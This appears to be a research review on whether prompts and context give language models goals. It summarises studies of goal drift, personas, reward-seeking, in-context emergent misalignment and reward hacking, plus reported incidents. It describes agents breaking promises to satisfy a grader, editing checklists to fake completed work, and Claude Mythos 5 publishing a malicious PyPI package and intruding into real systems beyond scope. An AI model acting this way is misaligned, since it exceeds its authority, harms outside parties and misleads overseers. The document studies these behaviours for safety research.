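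Developers publish test results for newer models in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) includes a general test of jailbreaks on models from four companies, which were current in July 2026:

| Model | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% |

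Muse Spark 1.0, the previous version of Meta's model, had a rate of 25.2%, so a developer can make large improvements between releases. The wide range also shows that newer models aren't automatically safer. But these figures combine the effects of all the changes a developer made. They also don't show how the success rate varies with the number of examples, so we can't use them to determine whether training has lowered α or only raised C.

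Some companies also screen a model's inputs or outputs with separate programs called classifiers. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, the two products in its title use the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers on top. A classifier could block a harmful answer even if hundreds of examples had made the model likely to write it. A failed jailbreak against such a product therefore doesn't show that post-training removed the behaviour from the model.

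## Is a goal given in a prompt more than a task?

Even the model that learned from examples to answer as a narcissist was just performing a task, since it only had to accept or reject statements. Someone with a narcissist's goals would also seek admiration for years, find ways to get it in a new job or a hospital ward, and lose friends over it.

An experiment on goals therefore has to test more than accuracy. It should check whether the behaviour lasts through long tasks, carries over to situations the prompt didn't mention, and persists when it conflicts with the model's other aims. Researchers have begun to measure all three, though mostly in separate experiments.

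### How long does a stated goal last?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage the portfolio of an invented firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave each agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent looked up prices and bought or sold stocks. News articles and client emails then pushed it towards a rival goal, such as profit, but none contained an instruction to switch.

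The researchers called any departure from the stated goal "goal drift" and measured it by how agents invested their budgets. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure but 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the rival aim. Some of the drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a manager who hears that clients are unhappy might think the firm wants a compromise.

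An agent can also pass this test by buying the same kind of stock every quarter out of habit. In a harder version, the prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 quarters.

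The agents kept polluting stocks they already held more often than they bought new polluting ones, although the prompt had told them to sell. Choosing clean stocks with this quarter's money is a task an agent can do without considering the rest of its portfolio. An agent whose behaviour kept tending towards low emissions would also have sold the polluting stocks it already held. By that standard, several of these agents were performing the task without fully having the goal.

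### What displaces it?

Arike and colleagues first tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most drift scores fell well below their earlier level. They then kept the first phase but replaced the agent's messages with random strings. Drift grew with the number of these messages, so the team concluded that agents drift mainly because they imitate the pattern in their context. However, an agent that copies random strings can't trade, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it isn't pursuing the rival goal.

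A later experiment gives better evidence. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same trading job with a firmer prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent that had drifted over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal on their own, continued the drift. The system prompt still stated the original goal, so the change in their behaviour came from the record of earlier decisions. All the models inherited the same record, though, and a different record might have had different effects.

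Such a record works like a many-shot prompt. Each past quarter shows a situation and what the agent did in it, so after 30 quarters the goal in the system prompt competes with 30 demonstrations of pursuing something else. An agent that keeps pursuing its goal adds demonstrations of doing so, which may partly explain why goals seem stable in easy tests.

Menon and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt so that it asked for low emissions. In the other, the system prompt asked for profit and a user's message asked for low emissions. Three of the models illustrate how little one result predicts another:

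| | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal under pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovers from another agent's drift | Yes | No | No |
| Adopts a new goal when the system prompt changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follows the system prompt over a user | Always | Usually | Rarely |

Qwen3-235B kept maximising profit even though the system prompt no longer included that goal, so it must have taken the goal from the record of its own actions. The goal persisted in the context rather than in the model. Without that record, the same weights would presumably have followed the new prompt.

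These tests are short compared with real work. Arike and colleagues noted in 2025 that agents were already writing millions of tokens to solve some engineering problems, many times more than the agents in either study had to read.

### Goals that conflict with trained values

A goal in a prompt also competes with what the model already tends to do. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in their system prompt and then twelve programming requests in a row. One rule was to write passwords directly into the code to make testing easier. The code contained comments opposing the rule, some written as tips from a colleague and others as warnings from auditors.

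GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule that put speed ahead of security checks, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. When the code had no comments, the model almost never broke a rule that put usefulness ahead of privacy, but when the code had comments, it nearly always did. By contrast, comments in favour of speed or convenience rarely led GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 to drop a rule that protected security or privacy, though Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy for usefulness.

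Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon a rule more readily when it opposes a value they hold strongly. The lopsided results support this, but a warning from auditors is also more believable when it favors privacy than when it opposes it. An agent could take the warning as information about what the company now wants. Some violations also weren't deliberate. GPT-5 mini broke the password rule increasingly often even without hostile comments, and a second language model used to check for planned violations didn't confirm that these were planned. The agent may have lost track of the rule.

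Menon and colleagues also told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue. Most of the newer models, including GPT-5 mini, largely followed this instruction for 45 steps, even as critically ill patients died and administrators asked for a change. So a goal stated in a prompt can persist despite a serious conflict with values that training presumably favoured, and the same model may keep one such goal and give up another.

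### A goal as part of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a network trained to predict text would pursue a stated goal. If a character named Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows to predict what comes next. Pretraining thus teaches a model to simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, goals and values belong to the Assistant, just as a character's ambitions belong to the character and not to the novelist.

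Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the idea is not new. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and aims of the people whose text they predict. In *Simulators*, published the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus compared the network to a simulator and the characters to things it simulates. Murray Shanahan and colleagues described conversations with chatbots as role play in 2023.

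The account suggests how a prompt could supply a goal that training never contained. Marks and colleagues call the simulation of characters a sort of "meta-agency", a general ability to pursue aims that a model can reuse with particular goals and beliefs. This report calls that reuse composition. The training text only has to include many people who pursue one thing for the sake of another, not a fund manager at Apex Capital who pursues profit for 16 quarters and then cuts emissions.

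The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer comes from models' internal activity. Researchers can break this activity down into features, each of which responds to some recognisable kind of content. Features found in a pretrained model mostly still work after post-training, and in one comparison fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained version. Some features respond to sycophantic or secretive people in ordinary text, and adding them to the model's activity makes the Assistant behave the same way. Most relevant to prompts, the same directions in a model's activity account for changes of character caused by system prompts, examples or training. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. They also interpret some stranger behaviour, such as a Claude model inventing a secret goal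 for itself, as the model playing a borrowed character.

### Are there aims behind the characters?

The summary in Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. Marks and colleagues describe possibilities ranging from a network that runs characters as an operating system runs programs, with no aims of its own, to an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, known in the field as a shoggoth after H. P. Lovecraft's monster. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism could learn to try out characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

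One experiment rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads or request a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model it was based on was usually close to even across 50 versions of the test. Post-training had therefore changed predictions about a coin as well as the Assistant's own lines. This could mean that the network has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

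Critics of the post object that its theory can explain almost any result after the fact. A model trained to write insecure code may also start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that a person who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed harmless. A defender can reply that the evidence only has to make malice more likely. If one possible assistant in a hundred is malicious, and malicious ones are five times as likely to write such code, seeing the code raises the proportion to about five in a hundred.

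Another case is harder to dismiss. After training on old-fashioned names for birds, a model answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. Still, the theory's supporters mostly interpreted known results, and successful predictions of new ones would be stronger evidence.

Another objection is that the Assistant may stop resembling any character in the training text as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen, though they didn't find their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes selection as a transfer of money between traders who bet on what the model will write. A trader's wealth corresponds to a character's prior probability. Earlier training made most characters implausible and left their traders with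 almost no money, so a few examples of helpfulness can only move money among the traders who are still rich. One reply argues that developers can still shape a model's values in advance, even though the training text contains no real, well-behaved superintelligences. The disagreement is partly about composition, since the reply assumes that familiar values can extend to circumstances that no text describes.

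### Do characters share a way of valuing things?

When a prompt asks for an evil character, the model might keep the Assistant's preferences and merely imitate someone else's. Or the prompt might change what the model itself represents as good. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the difference in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They repeatedly offered the model two tasks, let it choose which to do, and turned the choices into a score for each of 6,000 tasks. They then fitted a simple formula to predict the scores from the model's activity x after it had read a task:

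predicted score = w · x + b.

The list of numbers w is a direction in the model's activity that the team calls the preference vector. With no persona in the prompt, the predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the model's choices.

The team then applied the same vector to other personas. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a formula that captured only the Assistant's preferences should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's choices. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 instead. That is a weak relationship, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but for every other persona, too, the formula's predictions matched the persona's choices better than the Assistant's preferences did.

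Changing the activity had a much larger effect. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time, averaged over six personas. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 5% of the time. In open conversation, adding the vector could make the evil persona more evil, but it didn't make the Assistant measurably more evil.

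These results suggest that the personas partly share a way of representing what is good, and that the prompt changes what counts as good. A prompted preference therefore looks like more than a list of answers. Even a short instruction such as "you adore cheese" shifted the predicted scores of tasks about cheese in step with the model's choices. But each choice was a single decision between two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference would last. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of one set of preferences underlying all the personas, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them all. This is only modest evidence against such an agent, because they tested only seven personas.

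### Do the effects survive a change of wording?

If a prompt gives a model a trait, the trait should have similar effects when someone describes it in other words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the effects of 57 attributes, such as age, values and tolerance for risk, on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the same question twice, changed one attribute in between, and recorded how the log odds of the answer moved. For example, if a risk-loving persona accepts a job at a new company with a probability of 0.8 and a cautious one with a probability of 0.5, the effect is

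log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.39.

Zhou and colleagues compared these effects before and after post-training. They predicted each model's effects after post-training by multiplying all its original effects by one number. These predictions scored between 62 and 79 on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting no effect and 100 is perfect. Post-training had therefore mostly made existing effects stronger or weaker, as we would expect if prompts draw on personas from pretraining. Predicting one model's effects directly from another's worked less well, with a median score of 47.

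Some of the remaining changes followed a pattern. In OLMo-3, post-training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each kind of question improved predictions for 45 new questions by 3.1 points. But multipliers taken from another model, even after their overall strength was adjusted, did worse than a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 comparisons.

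In all six models tested, when the prompt was reworded, measuring the effects again gave better predictions than reusing the old measurements from the same model. Changing only the examples in the prompt often made the predictions less inaccurate than rewording did. So a persona's effects can extend to unfamiliar questions but still depend on how the prompt describes the persona. This weakens the case that such prompts supply goals, though the models were small, they only had to choose between two answers, and most of the attributes weren't goals.

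### When training decides whose wishes count

A goal stated in a prompt may matter less than one produced by training. Developers often use an automated grader to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to help users and one that aims for reward behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

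The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the roles reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when leadership prefers it.

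The team could have stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, but models tend to recognise such statements as a test and give the answer the tester seems to want. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its work without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

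| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The supervisor's request was the same in every case, and both versions of o3 read the same documents, so neither the prompt nor the documents alone can explain the difference. Further reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a similar change in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

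In the team's programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86 points on one question of programming style, compared with 33 points for the original model. These figures don't describe the released o3, which had further training.

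This comes closer to a goal than anything in the classification experiments. The late version of o3 tended towards the same outcome, the grader's approval, by keeping its promise in one case and breaking it in the other. To test similarly whether a prompt had supplied a goal, an experimenter could state an outcome in the prompt, change the model's beliefs about how to bring it about, and see whether its behaviour changed to match.

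Even a goal learned in training may apply only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since the same model might try to satisfy the user in a chat but the grader in a programming task. A prompt that makes a conversation look like a programming test could then determine which aim the model pursues without creating either.

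## Can context produce objectives that nobody wrote?

Context could also lead a model to pursue something that its prompt never states. Examples of one kind of behavior may lead the model to adopt a character with many other traits. A stated goal may require the model to first achieve other things that the prompt's author never mentioned. In any long task, the results of the model's actions also enter its context, and they may change what the model is working towards.

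### Traits that come in a bundle

A prompt contained eight answers in which an assistant gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by a question about loneliness after moving abroad. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro advised the user to break off all contact with friends and family at home. When the same eight answers appeared as excerpts from documents, the model suggested learning a few phrases of the language and getting to know people.

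*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives these replies as an example of emergent misalignment, which training on insecure code can cause. The paper reports that Afonin and colleagues produced it using only examples in a prompt. Afonin's group explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context made it stronger. But their prompts both showed the model harmful text and invited it to write more by ending with an empty space for an answer.

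Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful answers affect a model differently as demonstrations than as reference material. They drew ten sets of eight harmful answers on each topic and asked Gemini 64 questions after each set. The same answers appeared either as demonstrations, each following a user's question, or as excerpts to consult. A second model judged the replies and counted only coherent ones as misaligned. The misalignment rate stayed below 1% with the excerpts. With the demonstrations, it was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. People who rated a sample of replies without knowing which version had produced them found a similar gap. The gap was also similar in a narrower test on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime.

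A Bayesian account of personas predicts this gap. Suppose the assistant has a one in a thousand chance of being reckless about everything, and a reckless assistant is twice as likely as an ordinary one to give each bad answer. Eight bad answers multiply the odds that the assistant is reckless by 2⁸, from 1 to 999 up to 256 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.2. If other people wrote the bad advice, it is about equally likely whichever assistant is reading it, so the odds stay about the same.

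Further tests complicate this explanation. Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice in several ways:

| How the prompt presents the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, ending with an empty answer | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |
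| A log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |

The instruction had no such effect when the advice was sound. Gemini gave no misaligned answers in a test with harmless documents of the same length. The effect required both a bad pattern and an instruction to continue it.

The log result is hard for the Bayesian account to explain, since an assistant's own record should be good evidence of its character. The researchers also put the harmful answers into real earlier turns of a conversation, where the evidence should be stronger still. Gemini then gave misaligned answers only 4.8% of the time for finance and 1.0% for sports, compared with 53% to 68% on the same questions after demonstrations. Perhaps Gemini treated the demonstrations as a request for another answer of the same kind, and had learned in post-training that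 a real conversation can recover from bad replies.

Following a request can't explain everything either. xAI's Grok 4.1 was told to continue in the manner of earlier text. When that text was in the assistant's own turns, 35.2% of Grok's answers were misaligned for finance and 19.0% for sports. When the same text came from a software tool, the rates were 1.0% and 1.9%. So Grok's answers depended on whose conduct the text recorded, though these figures come from only three sets of examples. For Gemini, the source of the text made almost no difference.

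Both explanations make this a case of selection. The prompt contained nothing about loneliness, so the model must have used a general idea of recklessness from training. It is less clear that other traits came with it, since cutting off one's family to force a fresh start is the same recklessness in a new setting. Examples of false beliefs are better evidence that several traits arrive together, because they weren't harmful advice but still raised Gemini's rate of misaligned answers by 16.4 points compared with documents. However, the judge may have marked some answers down merely for being false.

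The effect also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but the test had only 32 answers per condition. A model with a true rate of 5% would still give no misaligned answers in such a test about a fifth of the time. More examples don't always strengthen the effect. Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two to eight examples of financial advice but 7.8% with 64, as it refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaks usually grow stronger with more examples, but this comparison used only one collection of examples, so something other than their number may have caused the drop.

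Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment from prompts differs from misalignment from training. They trained four models on insecure code and tested them on ordinary user requests. The models behaved worst on requests that their original versions represented similarly to the training data. The average correlation between a request's distance from that data and evil behaviour was −0.75, compared with −0.08 when a system prompt told the original models to be evil and +0.43 when the prompt contained eight examples of evil answers. Li and colleagues conclude that training on bad code does not simply switch a model to an evil persona.

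Prompts could still act as a general switch. But Li and colleagues apparently measured every distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never read, so there was little reason to expect those models to behave better as the distance grew. Their examples of evil answers also covered broad questions from the start, so they are a poor test of whether the effects of narrow examples spread.

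### A secret goal for the asking

A prompt can also imply that the model has a goal without naming it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that it could stay helpful while keeping this goal hidden, and gave the user an ordinary answer.

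In a stock story about AI takeover, a machine turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. They suggest that the network represented the Assistant as an AI and produced a secret that a fictional AI might have. On that reading, the researchers specified that there was a secret goal, and its content came from pretraining.

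Here the context selected an existing idea, but there is very little evidence that the model had a goal. Any fluent continuation of the sentence had to name something, and nothing in the visible reply would have helped produce paperclips. Researchers could test whether this was more than role-play by letting the model keep its reasoning and giving it jobs where it must choose between a supplier with a better price and one that makes more paperclips. If it kept choosing the second supplier across different jobs, the completed sentence would have become a goal in the sense used for the booking agent.

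### Goals that need other goals

An agent told to get a traveller to Lisbon cheaply may need to find a coach timetable, though nobody asked for one. Such subgoals help make agents useful. They become a problem when they involve doing something that the person who set the original, acceptable goal would have forbidden.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The prompt set the objective but didn't specify a method. It also told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), also from Anthropic, examines these cases and adds a fourth.

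The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It found a document showing that a simulated employee regularly installed a certain Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public library for such software. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name and steal the target's login details when the employee installed it. To publish, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn seemed to require a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. The chain ran as follows, each item being a means to the one before it:

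flag ← login details ← malicious package ← PyPI account ← email address ← phone number ← money

After Mythos 5 failed to get the money, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published its package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

Nobody wrote "obtain cryptocurrency" in the prompt, yet the search for money doesn't look like a new lasting goal. In Anthropic's timeline, the model looked for a phone number and money between its 300th and 560th actions. It published the package at around the 1,400th, after getting an email address that required neither. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. The model composed the search from two sources. Training supplied general knowledge of hacking and of how people register accounts,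 and the exercise supplied the flag, the employee's habit and the obstacles.

### Did the model think it was a game?

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. If it believed this, it may have been following the apparent request, since the exercise was to attack simulated systems. Anthropic favoured this explanation in July, but wrote in September that it shouldn't have relied so much on the model's own statements.

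Later tests give reasons for doubt. Separate copies of Mythos 5, each shown a single result from the incident, rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

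With one added line stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package there, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to have affected what it did, but it kept that belief too easily, and strong hints that the belief was false didn't stop the attack.

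The model's own recent actions were part of the reason it continued. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope and measured how often the model stopped at once:

| Model's turns since the reminder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays in which it stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |

A model can thus become more likely to pursue a subgoal just because the context records steps towards it. Menon's team saw something similar when Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit after that goal was removed from the system prompt. In both cases the record conflicted with a written instruction, and the more recent text had more influence on the model.

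In another incident, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and attacked neighbouring systems. When Anthropic replayed the case with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. Its search for new targets had therefore depended on having no legitimate way to stop.

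None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope, so some of the harm came from a vague request. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. That mistake was about what the goal covered and didn't require a new subgoal. The models were also instructed to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are limited evidence about everyday use. Still, they weren't purely accidental, since in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

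### Scores that return to the prompt

Developers often let a model try a task, put a score or an error message in its context, and ask it to try again. The weights stay fixed, but this process still pushes the model's output toward satisfying whatever produces the feedback. In-context reward hacking occurs when the feedback improves but the output gets no better, or gets worse, by the standard the feedback is meant to reflect.

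In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times, with a second copy of the model as judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores appeared when the model revising the essays and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when one saw more than the other.

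A fresh copy of the judge that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones, which suggests that the conversation had made the original judge lenient. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. But if the essays had exploited a general weakness in GPT-3.5's scoring, the fresh copy should have scored them too highly as well. If the conversation did cause the leniency, the author needed no goal beyond the one in its instructions, to write a better essay.

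Feedback can change how a model pursues a goal. In a study led by Alexander Pan, a model revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxicity, but it may have helped the model meet its stated goal.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes models that came to target the measure of success itself. The models received a low reward for not finishing a checklist of research tasks and were then prompted to reflect on how to do better. They could get a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work appear complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts without feedback, but it did in 2% of runs with feedback and reflection. Other models did so at rates of up to 97%.

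The model never cheated in 10,000 attempts without feedback, so the feedback must have helped it find the strategy. Editing a file and raising a score are both familiar, so the new behaviour is best described as composition. But the set-up also allows an innocent explanation. A model that is told its reward is too low and has to think about how to improve may reasonably conclude that the user wants a higher reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues add that some models tried to finish the remaining work, although the prompt had said it was too late. In their hardest task, which required rewriting the code that calculated the reward, reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to cheat.

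### When wrong feedback changes the task

More recent models can lose track of a task without any obvious cheating. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems with a few visible tests and swapped the correct outputs of two of those tests. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed.

For example, suppose the problem asks for the largest number in a list. The tests should pair [3, 8] with 8 and [1, 3] with 3. After these two outputs are swapped, a correct program fails because the expected output of the first test is now 3. A model that sees only this failure might decide that the problem asks for the smallest number. Its new program passes the wrong test but fails most of the correct ones.

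All six models in the study solved fewer problems as turns went by. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 changed its program to fit wrong tests and often reversed the change when a correct test appeared. For most models, 40% to 70% of errors involved drifting from the stated problem to a different one. Simply writing the wrong answer into the program was fairly rare.

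Here the context produced an objective that neither the problem's author nor the researchers had written. The researchers had only swapped two outputs, and the model made up a new problem that would make sense of one of them. The mistake may be reasonable, because a test is normally evidence of what the user wants, and a human programmer might also suspect they had misread the problem after an unexpected failure. But a good programmer would weigh the test against the original statement, and GPT-5's reversals suggest that it gave the latest message too much weight.

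Training can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Reinforcement learning on programming raised the number of such errors from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B, a small open model. When Chen and colleagues added problems with wrong tests to the training, the number fell to 85, of which 64 were cases of drift.

### Can a model learn to seek reward from its prompt?

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) claims that language models carry out reinforcement learning while they read. The researchers' prompt lists all of a model's earlier answers to a task, each with a number labelled "Reward". The tasks include creative writing and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Answers improved as the record grew, and got worse when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the record.

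Song and colleagues cite the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal over time. If that were right, a prompt that made a model maximise a new signal would install a new goal. But their prompts also told the model either to try something different or to produce the best answer it could from its highest-scoring attempts. A model could improve by following those instructions and imitating its better answers. Kaneko and Baldwin's results are also consistent with this explanation. A stricter test would remove the instructions and the word "Reward", and give higher scores to answers that are wrong according to the task description.

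Such a record can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Chandra (2026) trained a separate program to remove the least useful parts of an agent's history. In a simulated science laboratory, this roughly halved the number of tokens the agent used without lowering its score. Much of an agent's improvement may therefore come from a fairly small part of its history.

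Song and colleagues also describe an experiment by Laskin and colleagues that comes closer to acquisition. A network was trained on many bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different chances of paying out. It was then tested on problems in which the best machines were the opposite of those in training, and it still improved as its record of choices and rewards grew. The network must have learned which machine to favour from its context, because its training had favoured the opposite choice. But it had already been trained to improve at earning rewards, so the context gave it a new target for an existing aim.

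## How far can alignment rest on prompts?

Context can push a model towards objectives that nobody chose, but developers also use it deliberately to make models behave well. Prompt-based alignment uses text in the context, such as instructions, sample conversations or a written code of conduct, to get good behaviour without changing the weights. It is inexpensive, and anyone can read the text and change it in minutes. Han (2023) adds in *In-Context Alignment* that a company could run assistants with different styles from one set of weights loaded on all its servers.

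Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this on models with up to 52 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. Their 4,600-word prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a helpful assistant, which two of the researchers had written without much planning. The assistant never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation in them, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt contained no refusals to copy, so the models probably picked up a type of character from it and drew on what they had learned in pretraining about how such a character responds to danger.

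Askell and colleagues also moved the effect of the prompt into the weights. They trained a model without the prompt C to match the predictions of the prompted model, by minimising

KL( p(text | C) ‖ p_new(text) ).

The same behavior can therefore come from a prompt or from the weights, and knowing which one produced it isn't enough to determine whether it was new to the model.

They still expected prompts to have serious limits, because a prompt may only get a model to imitate some mixture of its training text. For example, an assistant should be honest about what it can do, but a model that imitates honest-sounding people may imply that it can book a flight, since a person could.

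### Can three examples replace post-training?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that post-training mostly teaches a model the style of an assistant. They replaced post-training with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three carefully written answers. One answer, to a question about torturing a friend who had stolen money, offered sympathy, an ethical warning and better suggestions. Other language models scored the replies to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt and 4.44 after post-training. Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with the prompt, averaging 4.33 compared with 4.47 after post-training.

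Lin and colleagues also checked, at each token of the post-trained models' answers, what the pretrained version would have written next. The pretrained version ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

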